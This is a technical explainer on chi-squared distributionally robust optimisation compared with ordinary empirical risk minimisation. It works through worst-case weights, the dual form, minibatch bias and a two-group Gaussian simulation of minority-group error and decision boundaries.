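# Chi-squared robust training and ordinary training: decision boundaries and minority-group error

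## What do the two training methods minimise?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a prediction model, minimises the average loss on the training data. Chi-squared distributionally robust optimisation (chi-squared DRO) instead minimises the worst-case average loss, which is the highest average that any reweighting of the training data within a set limit can produce. Interest in the method comes largely from a known weakness of ERM, which can produce a model with low error overall but very high error on a small group of people. Chi-squared DRO is meant to reduce the small group's error without anyone having to say who belongs to the group.

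### Loss, risk and error

A classifier is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a label, such as "will repay" or "will default". With two possible labels, it splits the inputs into two regions that meet at the decision boundary. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so with two features its boundary is a straight line. Training picks one classifier from a set called the model class, such as all straight lines or all decision trees up to a certain size.

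The natural score for a single prediction is the 0-1 loss: 1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right. Its average is the error rate, which is hard to minimise directly because it stays constant as the decision boundary moves, then jumps when the boundary crosses an example. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the standard solution is to train on a surrogate loss that is easier to optimise and keep the 0-1 loss for testing. One common surrogate is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is the true label (+1 or −1) and s is the classifier's score. The logistic loss is 0.13 for a correct prediction with ys = 2, 2.13 for a mistake with ys = −2, and 4.02 for a more confident mistake with ys = −4. The 0-1 loss is 1 for both mistakes. This difference matters for robust training, which sets its weights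 by the size of the loss.

Risk is the technical word for average loss. Write P for the training distribution, θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; Z) for the loss on an example Z. The average risk is then

R(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)],

and ERM minimises the version computed from the n training examples, each with weight 1/n. Now suppose the population is a mixture of groups, where group k has share α_k. The group risk R_k(θ) is the average loss within group k, and the average risk is the sum of the group risks weighted by their shares:

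R(θ) = α_1 R_1(θ) + … + α_K R_K(θ).

The worst-group risk is the largest of the group risks. Under the 0-1 loss, it is the worst-group error, which is the highest misclassification rate of any group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" when a model has a low average risk but a high worst-group risk.

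### Why a small group counts for little in the average

In a dataset that is 5% minority and 95% majority, a classifier with 30% error on the minority and 5% on the majority has a total error of 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 5 = 6.25%. If the boundary moves so that minority error drops by 20 points, to 10%, that drop alone lowers total error by only 1 point. If the same move raises majority error by 1.1 points, to 6.1%, total error becomes 6.295%, slightly worse than before. The break-even rise in majority error is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 points.

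More generally, a one-point rise in majority error offsets a fall of (1 − α)/α points in minority error, where α is the minority's share. That fall is 4 points at a share of 20%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. ERM still gives the minority some weight. With a smooth loss and a 5% minority, it stops where a further small shift of the boundary would raise the majority's risk by a nineteenth of the amount it would lower the minority's.

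In gradient-based training, each group contributes to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, in proportion to its share of the sample. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of students' answers, makes this point about English language learners. High-scoring English learners account for less than 1% of all responses in that dataset, so lowering the average loss on the other responses by 1 outweighs raising the average loss on theirs by 99.

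Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, used ERM to train a linear classifier on CivilComments, a benchmark for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The classifier's mean accuracy was 89.1%, but its accuracy on the worst of 16 groups was 2.2%. Each group combines a mention of some identity with a true label, so a classifier that almost always predicts the more common label would get roughly these scores. The 2.2% is probably near the extreme of how much a group's small share of the data can lower its accuracy.

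Large pretrained models have the same problem. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated two majority groups with 45% of the training data each and two minority groups with 5% each. They tested TabPFN, a model that makes predictions for a new table by attending to its labelled rows. On a test set with equal groups, its accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was about 31% on the worst group. For a typical majority case, 97% of the model's attention fell on rows from the case's own group, compared with 23% for a typical minority case. TabPFN does not fit its parameters to the new table, so this experiment does not directly test ERM, but it suggests that greater model capacity alone does not remove the problem.

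### When one boundary cannot serve both groups

The arithmetic above assumes that helping the minority hurts the majority, which happens only when no single boundary in the model class is best for both groups. If such a boundary exists, a small minority share does harm only by leaving few minority examples to learn from.

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, describe an extreme case in which a single feature predicts the label perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. A positive value means "yes" for the majority and "no" for the minority. The most accurate linear classifier gets every majority case right and every minority case wrong. Adding group membership as an input does not fix this. Membership can shift the threshold, but the predictive feature keeps the same coefficient in both groups, so no linear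 classifier exceeds 50% accuracy on both at once.

The same is true of some nonlinear classifiers. Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest gap, over all possible data distributions, between the loss of the best single classifier and the loss of the best set of separate classifiers, one per group. They prove that it is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of bounded size. Trees of unlimited size have no cost of coupling, since they can branch on group membership and treat each group separately. Flexibility helps in this way only if the inputs reveal the group. If two people with identical features need different answers, any classifier will get one of them wrong.

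Milder conflicts are more typical. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) simulates one, with 80% of the data drawn from one bell-shaped cloud and 20% from another. A straight line could separate the labels within either cloud, but no single line could separate them in both. The simulated people also adjusted their features slightly in response to the model. After 30 rounds of retraining, ERM reached 89.3% accuracy on the majority and 54.0% on the minority.

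### The chi-squared ball and the robust objective

Chi-squared DRO changes the exchange rate by letting the weights move. The chi-squared divergence measures how far a reweighted distribution Q lies from the training distribution P:

D(Q||P) = E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²].

The ratio dQ/dP is an example's weight under Q divided by its weight under P. For n training examples, a reweighting is a list of non-negative weights w_1, …, w_n that average 1, and the divergence is the mean of (w_i − 1)², which is the variance of the weights. Leaving every weight at 1 gives a divergence of 0. Doubling a group's share of the total weight from 5% to 10%, and scaling down the other weights evenly, gives 0.053. Raising the group's share to 50% in the same way gives 4.26.

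The chi-squared ball of radius r is the set of all distributions Q with D(Q||P) ≤ r. Every member of it is a reweighting of P, so none contains a kind of example that the training distribution lacks. The robust objective is the highest average loss anywhere in the ball,

R_rob(θ; r) = sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] : D(Q||P) ≤ r },

and training looks for the θ that makes it as small as possible. Hu and colleagues describe this as a game in which an adversary reweights the losses to do the most damage and a learner then minimises the reweighted loss. At r = 0 the ball contains P alone, and the method is ERM.

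Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone within a group has the same loss in the earlier trade-off. The minority's loss is 0.30 at the first boundary and 0.10 at the second, while the majority's is 0.05 and 0.061. A ball of radius 1 allows the minority's share to rise from 5% to about 27%. The worst-case average is then 0.117 at the first boundary and 0.071 at the second, so the robust objective favours the second, although its plain average is slightly higher. Under these weights, a one-point rise in majority loss cancels out a fall of about 2.7 points in minority loss, compared with 19 points under ordinary training. Real losses vary within groups, and the worst-case weights then fall on high-loss examples from both.

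In the simulation by Peet-Pare and colleagues, robust training over a divergence ball of this general family made accuracy nearly equal in the two groups, at 68.7% for the majority and 67.0% for the minority. Minority accuracy rose by 13 points, but majority accuracy fell by more than 20 points and overall accuracy fell from 83.4% to 68.4%.

These formulas contain no group labels. The weights depend on the losses, so a minority gains weight only to the extent that its members have high losses. Group DRO, by contrast, reweights whole groups and so needs group labels. If r is large enough for the ball to contain a group's own distribution, the robust objective is an upper bound on that group's risk, because it is the worst-case risk over the ball. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that this bound is close when losses differ mainly between groups, and loose when a group with a low average loss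 has a tail of high losses. When the bound is loose, training may mainly reduce losses in the tail of a group that was already doing well.

### Two conventions for the radius

Papers on this method define the divergence in two ways, and the same number can mean two different radii. Hashimoto and colleagues use the definition above, as does the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Others put a factor of 1/2 in front and write ρ for the radius, among them Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Since ½D ≤ ρ is the same condition as D ≤ 2ρ, the conversion is

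r = 2ρ.

A radius of ρ = 0.5 in those papers is r = 1 here.

The convention can change even within one document, so it is worth checking for each formula. The lecture notes by Namkoong and Deng (2023), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, introduce the divergence without the 1/2 and later use it with the 1/2. Hashimoto and colleagues define their ball without the 1/2, but a constant in their training formula contains the factor of 2 from the version with it. Using that formula as written means training for a radius twice the stated one. The order of Q and P also matters. D(P||Q) ≤ r defines a different set from the Pearson ball described here, which Kuhn and colleagues call the Neyman ball.

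### The closest alternative, and where the method came from

Conditional value at risk at level α is the average loss over the α-fraction of training points with the highest loss (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). Like the chi-squared objective, it is a worst case over reweightings of the examples, but it caps each example's relative weight at 1/α, whereas the chi-squared ball limits the variance of the weights.

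Both objectives come from operations research. Kuhn and colleagues trace the distributional idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, optimises for the worst value in a set of possible parameters and ignores how likely each value is, which often makes its solutions too cautious. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed sets of distributions around a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data, with a radius that sets their size.

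Much of the early work with such balls shrank the radius as the sample grew, because it addressed sampling noise. Duchi and Namkoong hold the radius fixed because they are concerned with populations that shift or contain unrecorded subgroups, and more data of the same kind solves neither problem.

Hashimoto and colleagues applied the chi-squared ball to unknown demographic groups, mainly for online services that do not ask users for demographic information. They defend the worst-case aim by citing John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement does as much as possible for the worst-off group. They also call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the examples it gives more weight may not match groups known to have suffered discrimination.

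## Which examples does robust training weight up, and by how much?

For a given model, an explicit formula gives each example's worst-case weight in terms of the radius r and how the example's loss compares with the other losses.

### Small radii: the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

Hold the model fixed and write ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n for the losses, m for their mean and σ for their standard deviation. The task is to find the weights w_i in the ball that make the mean of w_i ℓ_i as large as possible. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, solve this in a few lines. Put w_i = 1 + u_i, so that the ball limits the mean square of the u_i to r. Since the u_i average 0, the weighted loss equals

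m + mean of u_i(ℓ_i − m).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The second term is therefore at most √r · σ, and it reaches that value when u_i is proportional to ℓ_i − m. The worst-case weights and the robust risk are then

w_i = 1 + √r (ℓ_i − m)/σ,

R_rob = m + √r σ.

If nine majority examples have a loss of 0.2 each and one minority example has a loss of 2.0, the mean loss is 0.38 and the standard deviation is 0.54. The minority example is then three standard deviations above the mean, and each majority example is a third of a standard deviation below it. At r = 1, robust training gives the minority example a weight of 4 and each majority example a weight of 2/3. This raises the minority's share of the total weight from 0.1 to 0.4 and the risk from 0.38 to 0.92.

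This solution is valid only while no weight is negative. The training example with the lowest loss has the lowest weight, so the condition is √r (m − ℓ_min) ≤ σ. In the two-group example, this condition holds up to r = 9, where the majority's weights reach 0, the minority has all the weight and the robust risk is 2.0. A larger radius does not increase the robust risk further, because no weighted average can exceed the highest loss.

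When the condition fails, m + √r σ is only an upper bound on the robust risk. Duchi and Namkoong prove that it exceeds the robust risk by at most r times the range of the losses. This guarantee is useful in their setting, where the radius shrinks as the sample grows, but very weak at a fixed radius of 1 or more. Some later work, such as *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026), states the condition when using the formula. Other work trains on the formula directly, which can go wrong as described under minibatches below.

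### Larger radii: the loss cut-off

Once the examples with the lowest losses have no weight left to give up, the others must supply the rest. Lagrange multipliers for the two constraints, on the average weight and on the divergence, show that the weight of every remaining example is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a common level η:

w_i = (ℓ_i − η)_+ / mean of (ℓ_j − η)_+.

Here (x)_+ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is the loss cut-off. Because the weights average 1, a divergence of at most r is the same as a mean squared weight of at most 1 + r, which is how *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) writes the constraint. The cut-off is the level at which the weights use up this allowance:

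mean of (ℓ_i − η)_+² = (1 + r) · [mean of (ℓ_i − η)_+]².

The small-radius solution is the special case where η = m − σ/√r and no loss is below η. In the example, η is −0.16 at r = 1, so no example is cut off. It rises to the majority's loss of 0.2 at r = 9.

The cut-off is easier to see when losses vary within the majority. Suppose that six of the nine majority examples have a loss of 0.1 and three have a loss of 0.4, which keeps their average at 0.2. At r = 1, the six get a weight of 0.50 each, the three get 1.04 each and the minority example gets 3.91. At r = 6, the cut-off is 0.28, so the six get no weight, while the three get 0.56 each and the minority example gets 8.31. The robust risk is then 1.73, slightly below the 1.74 that the mean-plus-deviation formula gives.

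The same solution leads to a second expression for the robust risk, called the dual:

R_rob = inf over η of { √(1 + r) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)_+²])^(1/2) + η }.

One half of the proof is short. For any η and any weights w in the ball,

E_P[wℓ] = η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)_+] ≤ η + (E_P[w²])^(1/2) · (E_P[(ℓ − η)_+²])^(1/2),

and E_P[w²] is at most 1 + r. The worst-case weights turn these inequalities into equalities at the right η. In the original example at r = 1, the first term of the dual is 1.08 and η is −0.16, which again gives 0.92.

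The dual replaces a search over n weights with a search over one number, the cut-off η. Hashimoto and colleagues use it to show that training ignores losses below η and squares the excess of those above, so large losses count disproportionately. An example twice as far above η as another has twice the weight. The square is specific to the chi-squared ball. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) derive the dual for a family of divergences, in which the power of the excess varies. Conditional value at risk is the limiting case with a power of 1, where every example above the cut-off has the same weight.

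Adding a constant to every loss, or multiplying all losses by a positive number, leaves the worst-case weights unchanged. The weights therefore stay just as uneven when the model improves and all losses shrink by the same factor. A common variant uses a penalty proportional to the divergence instead of a fixed radius. Its weights are (ℓ_i − η)_+/λ for a fixed λ, so they move back towards 1 as the losses get closer together.

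### How much weight a group gains

Suppose a minority with share α has one loss throughout, the majority has another, and the minority's is higher. The standard deviation is then √(α(1 − α)) times the gap between the two losses, and the gap cancels out of the weights. The minority's share of the total weight becomes

q = α + √(r α(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of 1, which it reaches at r = (1 − α)/α.

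| Minority share α | q at r = 0.25 | q at r = 1 | q at r = 4 | q at r = 9 | Radius at which q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 31% | 99 |
| 5% | 16% | 27% | 49% | 70% | 19 |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 70% | 100% | 9 |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 4 |

Because of the square root, even a small radius has a large effect. A radius of 0.25 triples the weight of a 5% minority, while increasing the radius from 4 to 9 raises that weight by less than half.

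Robust training shifts weight to the group with the higher loss, and the size of the gap between the groups' losses does not affect how much weight moves. If the majority has the higher loss, a 5% minority has no weight left at a radius of only 0.053.

### Which groups the ball covers

The formula for q describes how far a group's weight can rise. The ball of radius r contains the data distribution restricted to any event of probability at least 1/(1 + r), so the robust risk is an upper bound on the risk of any group with at least that probability.

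To prove it, let A be an event with probability a. Restricting the data to A gives every example in A a relative weight of 1/a and every other example a weight of 0. The divergence is

a(1/a − 1)² + (1 − a)(0 − 1)² = (1 − a)²/a + (1 − a) = 1/a − 1,

which is at most r exactly when a ≥ 1/(1 + r). The robust risk is therefore at least the average loss on any such part of the data, whatever defines it. A radius of 1 covers every half of the data, a radius of 9 every tenth and a radius of 19 every twentieth.

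Groups may also overlap, so that an example's features and label do not determine its group. The result still holds, by an argument that Levy and colleagues use. A group with share α is part of the whole population, so its relative weight cannot exceed 1/α anywhere. Since its weights average 1, their mean square is at most 1/α, and the divergence is at most 1/α − 1. Hashimoto and colleagues state a larger sufficient radius, (1/α − 1)². For a 10% group, their radius is 81, but 9 is enough.

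The guarantee is weaker for a smaller group. Reweighting within the ball can raise the group's share only to q, so if losses are never negative, the group's average loss is at most R_rob/q. For a 5% group and r = 1, this limit is about 3.7 times the robust risk, compared with a limit of 20 times the average risk under ordinary weighting.

The ball also contains reweightings that match no sizeable group. In a sample of n examples, a single example can have a weight as high as 1 + √(r(n − 1)). With 10,000 examples and r = 1, that is about 101, or 1% of the total weight, and the example may be mislabelled. Conditional value at risk at level 1/2, which also covers any half of the data, would limit the example's weight to 2.

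### An illustration: estimating a median

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that has one parameter, θ. Each person has a value Z, which is near −1 for 90% of people and near 1 for the other 10%, and the loss is the distance |θ − Z|. ERM returns the median, about −1.0, which is where the majority is. The estimate that minimises the worst-group risk is 0, halfway between the groups, and chi-squared DRO returns a value close to that.

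We can explain the result with the group weight formula by placing the whole majority at −1 and the whole minority at 1. For θ between the groups, the majority's loss is 1 + θ and the minority's is 1 − θ. The average loss is 1 + 0.8θ, which is lowest at θ = −1. When θ is below 0, the minority has the higher loss, so it receives weight q and the robust risk is 1 − (2q − 1)θ. If q is above one half, this risk falls as θ increases to 0, then rises because the majority has the higher loss. With α = 0.1, q passes one half at r = 16/9, or about 1.8, where the robust estimate jumps from −1 to 0.

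The jump comes from the absolute loss. With squared loss, the estimate moves gradually, from −0.8 under ERM to −0.5 at r = 0.25 and −0.2 at r = 1, and reaches 0 at the same radius of 16/9. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for conditional value at risk with squared loss, noisy data and any number of groups. In their setting, as robustness increases, the estimate moves from the overall mean to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any group's centre.

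In the exact version with absolute loss, moving to the midpoint lowers the minority's loss from 2 to 1 but raises the majority's from 0 to 1 and the average from 0.2 to 1. The trade-off can be milder for a classifier, because its boundary can change in more ways than a single number can.

### Two ways to train

The worst-case weights change with the model, so training has to find both. The most direct procedure alternates between them:

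1. Compute the loss of every training example under the current model.
2. Find η by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it, and compute the weights.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take a gradient step that lowers the weighted average loss.

Bisection works because the ratio of the mean squared excess to the square of the mean excess never falls as η rises, so the ratio at any trial value shows whether to raise or lower η. Step 3 can ignore the model's effect on the weights because the weights are already at a maximum, so small changes in them have no first-order effect on the risk. The gradient of the robust risk is therefore the weighted average of the examples' gradients. Duchi and Namkoong note that this holds as long as the losses are not all equal, because the worst-case weights are then unique. They used the procedure on datasets of roughly 1,000 to 100,000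 examples, and solved smaller problems in their dual form with a general convex solver. *Drago* (2024) also finds the weights by bisection, and combines them with model updates designed to reduce gradient noise.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is the robust risk, because it is the maximum of a set of convex functions. Gradient descent then cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The standard deviation of the losses may not be convex, even when the loss is. Duchi and Namkoong show that it has several local minima even for the distance loss |θ − X| with X spread evenly over five values.

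The second procedure, from Hashimoto and colleagues, fixes η and minimises

E_P[(ℓ(θ; Z) − η)_+²].

This is an ordinary average over examples, so standard stochastic gradient descent works without changing the sampling. One then repeats the training with other values of η and keeps the model with the lowest value of the full dual expression. For convex losses, that expression is convex in η, so a binary search finds the best value. For neural networks, η is another hyperparameter to tune.

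In one simulation with logistic loss, Hashimoto and colleagues used η = 0.95. A loss below 0.95 means the model gives the correct label a probability above about 39%, so training gave no weight to correctly classified examples or the mildest mistakes. When η is fixed, the effective radius changes with the losses. If every loss falls below η, the gradient is zero and training stops.

For a fixed radius, updating θ and the dual variables together by stochastic gradient descent is unstable, because the dual needs a second variable that appears in a denominator and can approach zero. Levy and colleagues cite an earlier report that the method failed to converge in practice.

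### What changes with minibatches

Large models train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, because computing every loss before each step would be too slow. The usual shortcut is to find the worst-case weights within each batch. This underestimates the robust risk on average, because the best η is chosen separately for each batch.

Suppose 10% of a large population has a loss of 2.0, the rest has a loss of 0.2, and training uses random batches of ten. About 35% of batches contain no minority example, so reweighting has no effect in them. At r = 1, the robust risk averages 0.79 across batches, compared with 0.92 for the full population, and the minority gets 33% of the weight on average instead of 40%. With batches of 100, the average robust risk is about 0.91.

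Levy and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least about as fast as one over the square root of the batch size for the chi-squared ball, and as one over the batch size for the penalised variant. Neither bound depends on the number of training examples or model parameters. In 2020 they tested mini-batch training on linear classifiers built on features from pretrained networks. Batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the best objective value with 9 to 36 times less computation than full-batch training. For the penalised variant on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, training took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with full batches. The bias was mostly small with batches of ten, except for the chi-squared ball in a digit-recognition task where typed digits made up about 1% of the data and most batches of ten would contain none.

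They also tried an estimator that removes most of the bias by combining batches of random sizes. It had better theoretical guarantees, but its gradients were noisier and it converged more slowly in practice.

The theory in that paper covers only convex losses, which excludes most neural networks. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) extends the guarantees to non-convex losses for a fixed-radius ball. Per-batch weighting has changed little. *Contextures* (2025) describes a version designed to resist outliers, which sorts the losses in each batch, finds the best η and holds it fixed while updating the model.

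Another approach is to store the most recent loss of each example and draw high-loss examples more often, so that a rare group can appear in more batches. This adds only one stored number per example, though some of the stored losses are out of date. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) developed the method in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* for a different divergence, with a penalty instead of a radius. In such penalised versions, an example's sampling probability rises with its own loss and never rises when another example's loss rises. As the model learns the hard examples, training therefore samples the others more often again.

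Recent work on language models often uses the mean-plus-deviation formula. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses it to analyze training on human preferences. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses it as the training loss in a similar setting. The loss of each batch is the mean plus √r times the standard deviation, with a small constant added to the variance.

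This formula needs no search for η, but it is equivalent to chi-squared DRO only while all the weights are non-negative. Its gradient gives each example the weight 1 + √r(ℓ_i − m)/σ, even when that is negative. In the ten-example case at r = 16, each majority example would have a weight of −1/3, so training would increase its loss. The exact solution would give it a weight of zero.

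## Where does each method put the boundary when one group is 5% of the data?

In a small simulation by Peet-Pare and colleagues, ordinary training (ERM) put the boundary almost exactly where it was best for the 95% majority, while chi-squared robust training (DRO) put it close to halfway between the two groups. Minority accuracy was 59.2% under ordinary training and 76.6% under robust training, while majority accuracy was 96.6% and 78.0%, respectively. We can calculate where each boundary should be in this simple example, and the calculation agrees with the ordinary training results but not with the robust ones.

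### The two-group Gaussian example

Each person has two features. Both features average 1 in group A, the majority, and 0.7 in group B. Within each group, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 0.1. A member of A is labeled positive if the sum of their two features exceeds 2, and a member of B if it exceeds 1.4. Each threshold equals the group's average sum, so half of each group is positive.

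A person with a sum of 1.7 is therefore negative in group A and positive in group B, so a classifier that uses only the features will misclassify such people in one of the groups. The paper uses a ten-feature version of this problem as an abstract model of hiring or college admissions, in which people from a disadvantaged group have less impressive CVs but are equally qualified.

The two features play the same role, so a sensible linear classifier weights them equally and predicts "positive" when their sum exceeds some threshold t. Setting t = 2 makes no mistakes on A, and setting t = 1.4 makes none on B. For any t in between, A's only errors are false positives, for people with sums between t and 2. B's only errors are false negatives, for people with sums between 1.4 and t. The sum has a variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.447, so

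error of A = Φ((2 − t)/0.447) − 1/2,

error of B = Φ((t − 1.4)/0.447) − 1/2,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Boundary t | Error of A | Error of B | Overall error when B is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0% | 41.0% | 2.1% |
| 1.9 | 8.9% | 36.8% | 10.2% |
| 1.8 | 17.3% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| 1.7 | 24.9% | 24.9% | 24.9% |

The midpoint, 1.7, gives the lowest worst-group error for a boundary of this form. Moving there from 2.0 lowers B's error by 16 points but raises A's by 25. This would increase overall error even if the groups were the same size, because a normal distribution is densest at its centre. A's threshold is at the centre of A, so the first small step away from 2.0 misclassifies many members of A, while the members of B that it corrects are in B's thinner upper tail.

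### Training and the loss cut-off

The experiment used three datasets of 10,000 points each, in which B made up 40%, 20% and 5%. Logistic regression was trained on each dataset by ERM and by chi-squared DRO. Both versions had an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, and ran for 15,000 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.05.

The robust version uses the procedure from Hashimoto and colleagues, with the loss cut-off fixed at η = 0.56. The logistic loss exceeds 0.56 when the margin (the score multiplied by the true label) is below about 0.29, or equivalently when the model gives the correct label a probability below 57%. Training therefore uses only the misclassified points and the correctly classified points about which the model is least confident.

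Chi-squared robust training weights each point above the cut-off in proportion to its excess loss. A point on the boundary has a loss of 0.69, which is 0.13 above the cut-off. The excess is 0.75 at a margin of −1 and 1.57 at −2, so a point misclassified at a margin of −2 has nearly twelve times the weight of a point on the boundary.

The authors chose 0.56 because it gave the two groups roughly equal accuracy on the 80/20 dataset, so that near-equality is a result of tuning. The choice used group labels, and they acknowledge that searching for a radius this way largely defeats the method's purpose. The other two datasets are a better test because the cut-off stayed the same, although the effective radius changed.

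### Accuracy at three group shares

| Share of B | Method | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | ERM | 79.7% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| 40% | Chi-squared DRO | 66.5% | 86.9% | 74.7% |
| 20% | ERM | 90.7% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| 20% | Chi-squared DRO | 75.1% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| 5% | ERM | 96.6% | 59.2% | 94.8% |
| 5% | Chi-squared DRO | 78.0% | 76.6% | 78.0% |

ERM's accuracy on B falls as B's share of the data shrinks. At a share of 5%, ERM classifies 59.2% of B correctly, which is about as low as it can go, since a boundary drawn for A alone would still classify 59.0% of B correctly.

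Robust training raised B's accuracy in all three datasets, but the smaller B's share was, the more errors it added on A for each error it avoided on B. At a 5% share, switching from ERM to DRO led to 87 fewer errors on B and 1,767 more on A per 10,000 people, a ratio of about 20 to 1. The ratio was about 7 to 1 at a 20% share and 1.2 to 1 at 40%. Overall accuracy fell by 17 points at a 5% share and by 1 point at 40%.

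On the 60/40 dataset, ERM left B about 10 points behind A, the larger group. Robust training overcorrected and left A 20 points behind B. As a result, worst-group accuracy, which robust training is meant to improve, fell from 70.1% with ERM to 66.5%.

### Recovering the boundaries from the accuracies

The paper plots the two boundaries for the 95/5 dataset but does not give their positions as numbers, so this section reconstructs them from the error formulas. Each group's accuracy implies a value of t, so every trained model gives two estimates of t, which should agree if the boundary has the form "sum above t". The last column below gives the boundary that exact minimisation would produce with unlimited data and no penalty. It was found by solving numerically for the threshold and the steepness of the scores together.

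| Share of B | Method | t implied by A's accuracy | t implied by B's accuracy | t under exact minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | ERM | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 20% | ERM | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| 5% | ERM | 1.96 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 40% | Chi-squared DRO, η = 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 20% | Chi-squared DRO, η = 0.56 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| 5% | Chi-squared DRO, η = 0.56 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.97 |

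The pairs of estimates agree well, with one partial exception. For the robust model at a 5% share, A's accuracy implies a threshold of 1.74 and B's implies 1.68. No single threshold could give both reported accuracies exactly, because both are above the 75.1% that the groups would share at the midpoint. If B's accuracy comes from about 500 people, a sampling error of two percentage points would be normal, and the mismatch is about twice that. The estimate from A is more reliable because it comes from about 9,500 people.

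ERM's boundaries are where theory predicts, because logistic regression without a penalty on the intercept makes the average predicted probability equal to the share of positive labels, which is one half here. A's errors are all false positives and B's are all false negatives, so the two groups must have roughly equal numbers of errors. In the 60/40 dataset, the reported accuracies imply about 1,218 errors on A and 1,196 on B. When B is 5% of the data, B's error rate must be roughly 19 times A's, which is possible only if the boundary is very close to 2.

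*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also uses Gaussian features to relate a linear classifier's accuracy on each subgroup to the make-up of the training data. It covers how to change that make-up and whether a fully balanced training set is the only one that gives the best robust performance. In the two-group example, equal shares would put ERM's boundary at 1.7, by symmetry.

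### Why a large radius cannot explain the 60/40 result

A radius that was too large can't fully explain the overshoot in the 60/40 dataset, because the example is symmetric. Peet-Pare and colleagues attribute the overshoot to such a radius, which they say made the model put too much weight on a worst-case distribution.

Write the classifier's score as k(S − t), where S is the sum of the features and the slope k sets how quickly the score changes with S. Hold k fixed for now. Let g(d) be a group's average contribution to the objective when its own threshold is a distance d from the boundary. For ERM this is the average logistic loss, and for robust training with a fixed cut-off it is the average of (ℓ − η)_+². The two groups have the same spread and the same symmetric labelling around their thresholds, so one function g serves for both. It is convex, has its minimum at d = 0 and takes the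 same value at d and −d. The objective is

F(t) = α_A g(2 − t) + α_B g(t − 1.4),

where α_A and α_B are the group shares. Any t above 2 or below 1.4 is further than necessary from both thresholds, so the minimum lies between them.

Now compare a boundary below the midpoint with its mirror image, 3.4 − t. For example, t = 1.56 is 0.44 from A's threshold and 0.16 from B's, while t = 1.84 is 0.16 from A's and 0.44 from B's. The mirror image swaps the two groups' distances, so

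F(t) − F(3.4 − t) = (α_A − α_B) · [g(2 − t) − g(t − 1.4)].

If A is the larger group and t is below 1.7, both factors are positive and the mirror image is better. The exact minimum must therefore lie between 1.7 and 2. This holds for every slope and cut-off, and also for every radius, because the dual expression for the robust risk only adds a minimisation over the cut-off.

As in the median example, the extra weight switches to the majority once the boundary passes the midpoint. A larger radius can therefore move the boundary closer to 1.7 but not past it to the minority's side.

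The reconstructed boundary of 1.56 is 0.14 below the midpoint. Sampling error with 10,000 points is far too small to explain that difference, so something other than the radius must have contributed.

### The effect of the radius when the slope is fixed

At a fixed slope, the boundary approaches the midpoint between the two groups' thresholds as the radius grows. The calculation is easiest for a very steep slope, where correctly classified points have almost no loss and a misclassified point's loss is nearly proportional to its distance from the boundary. With B at 5%, the best boundary is then 1.98 at r = 0 and about 1.89 at r = 20, and it approaches 1.70 as r grows without limit. In that limit only the highest loss matters. The people with the highest loss in each group are those right next to their own group's threshold, and their losses are equal in the two groups when the boundary is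 halfway between the thresholds.

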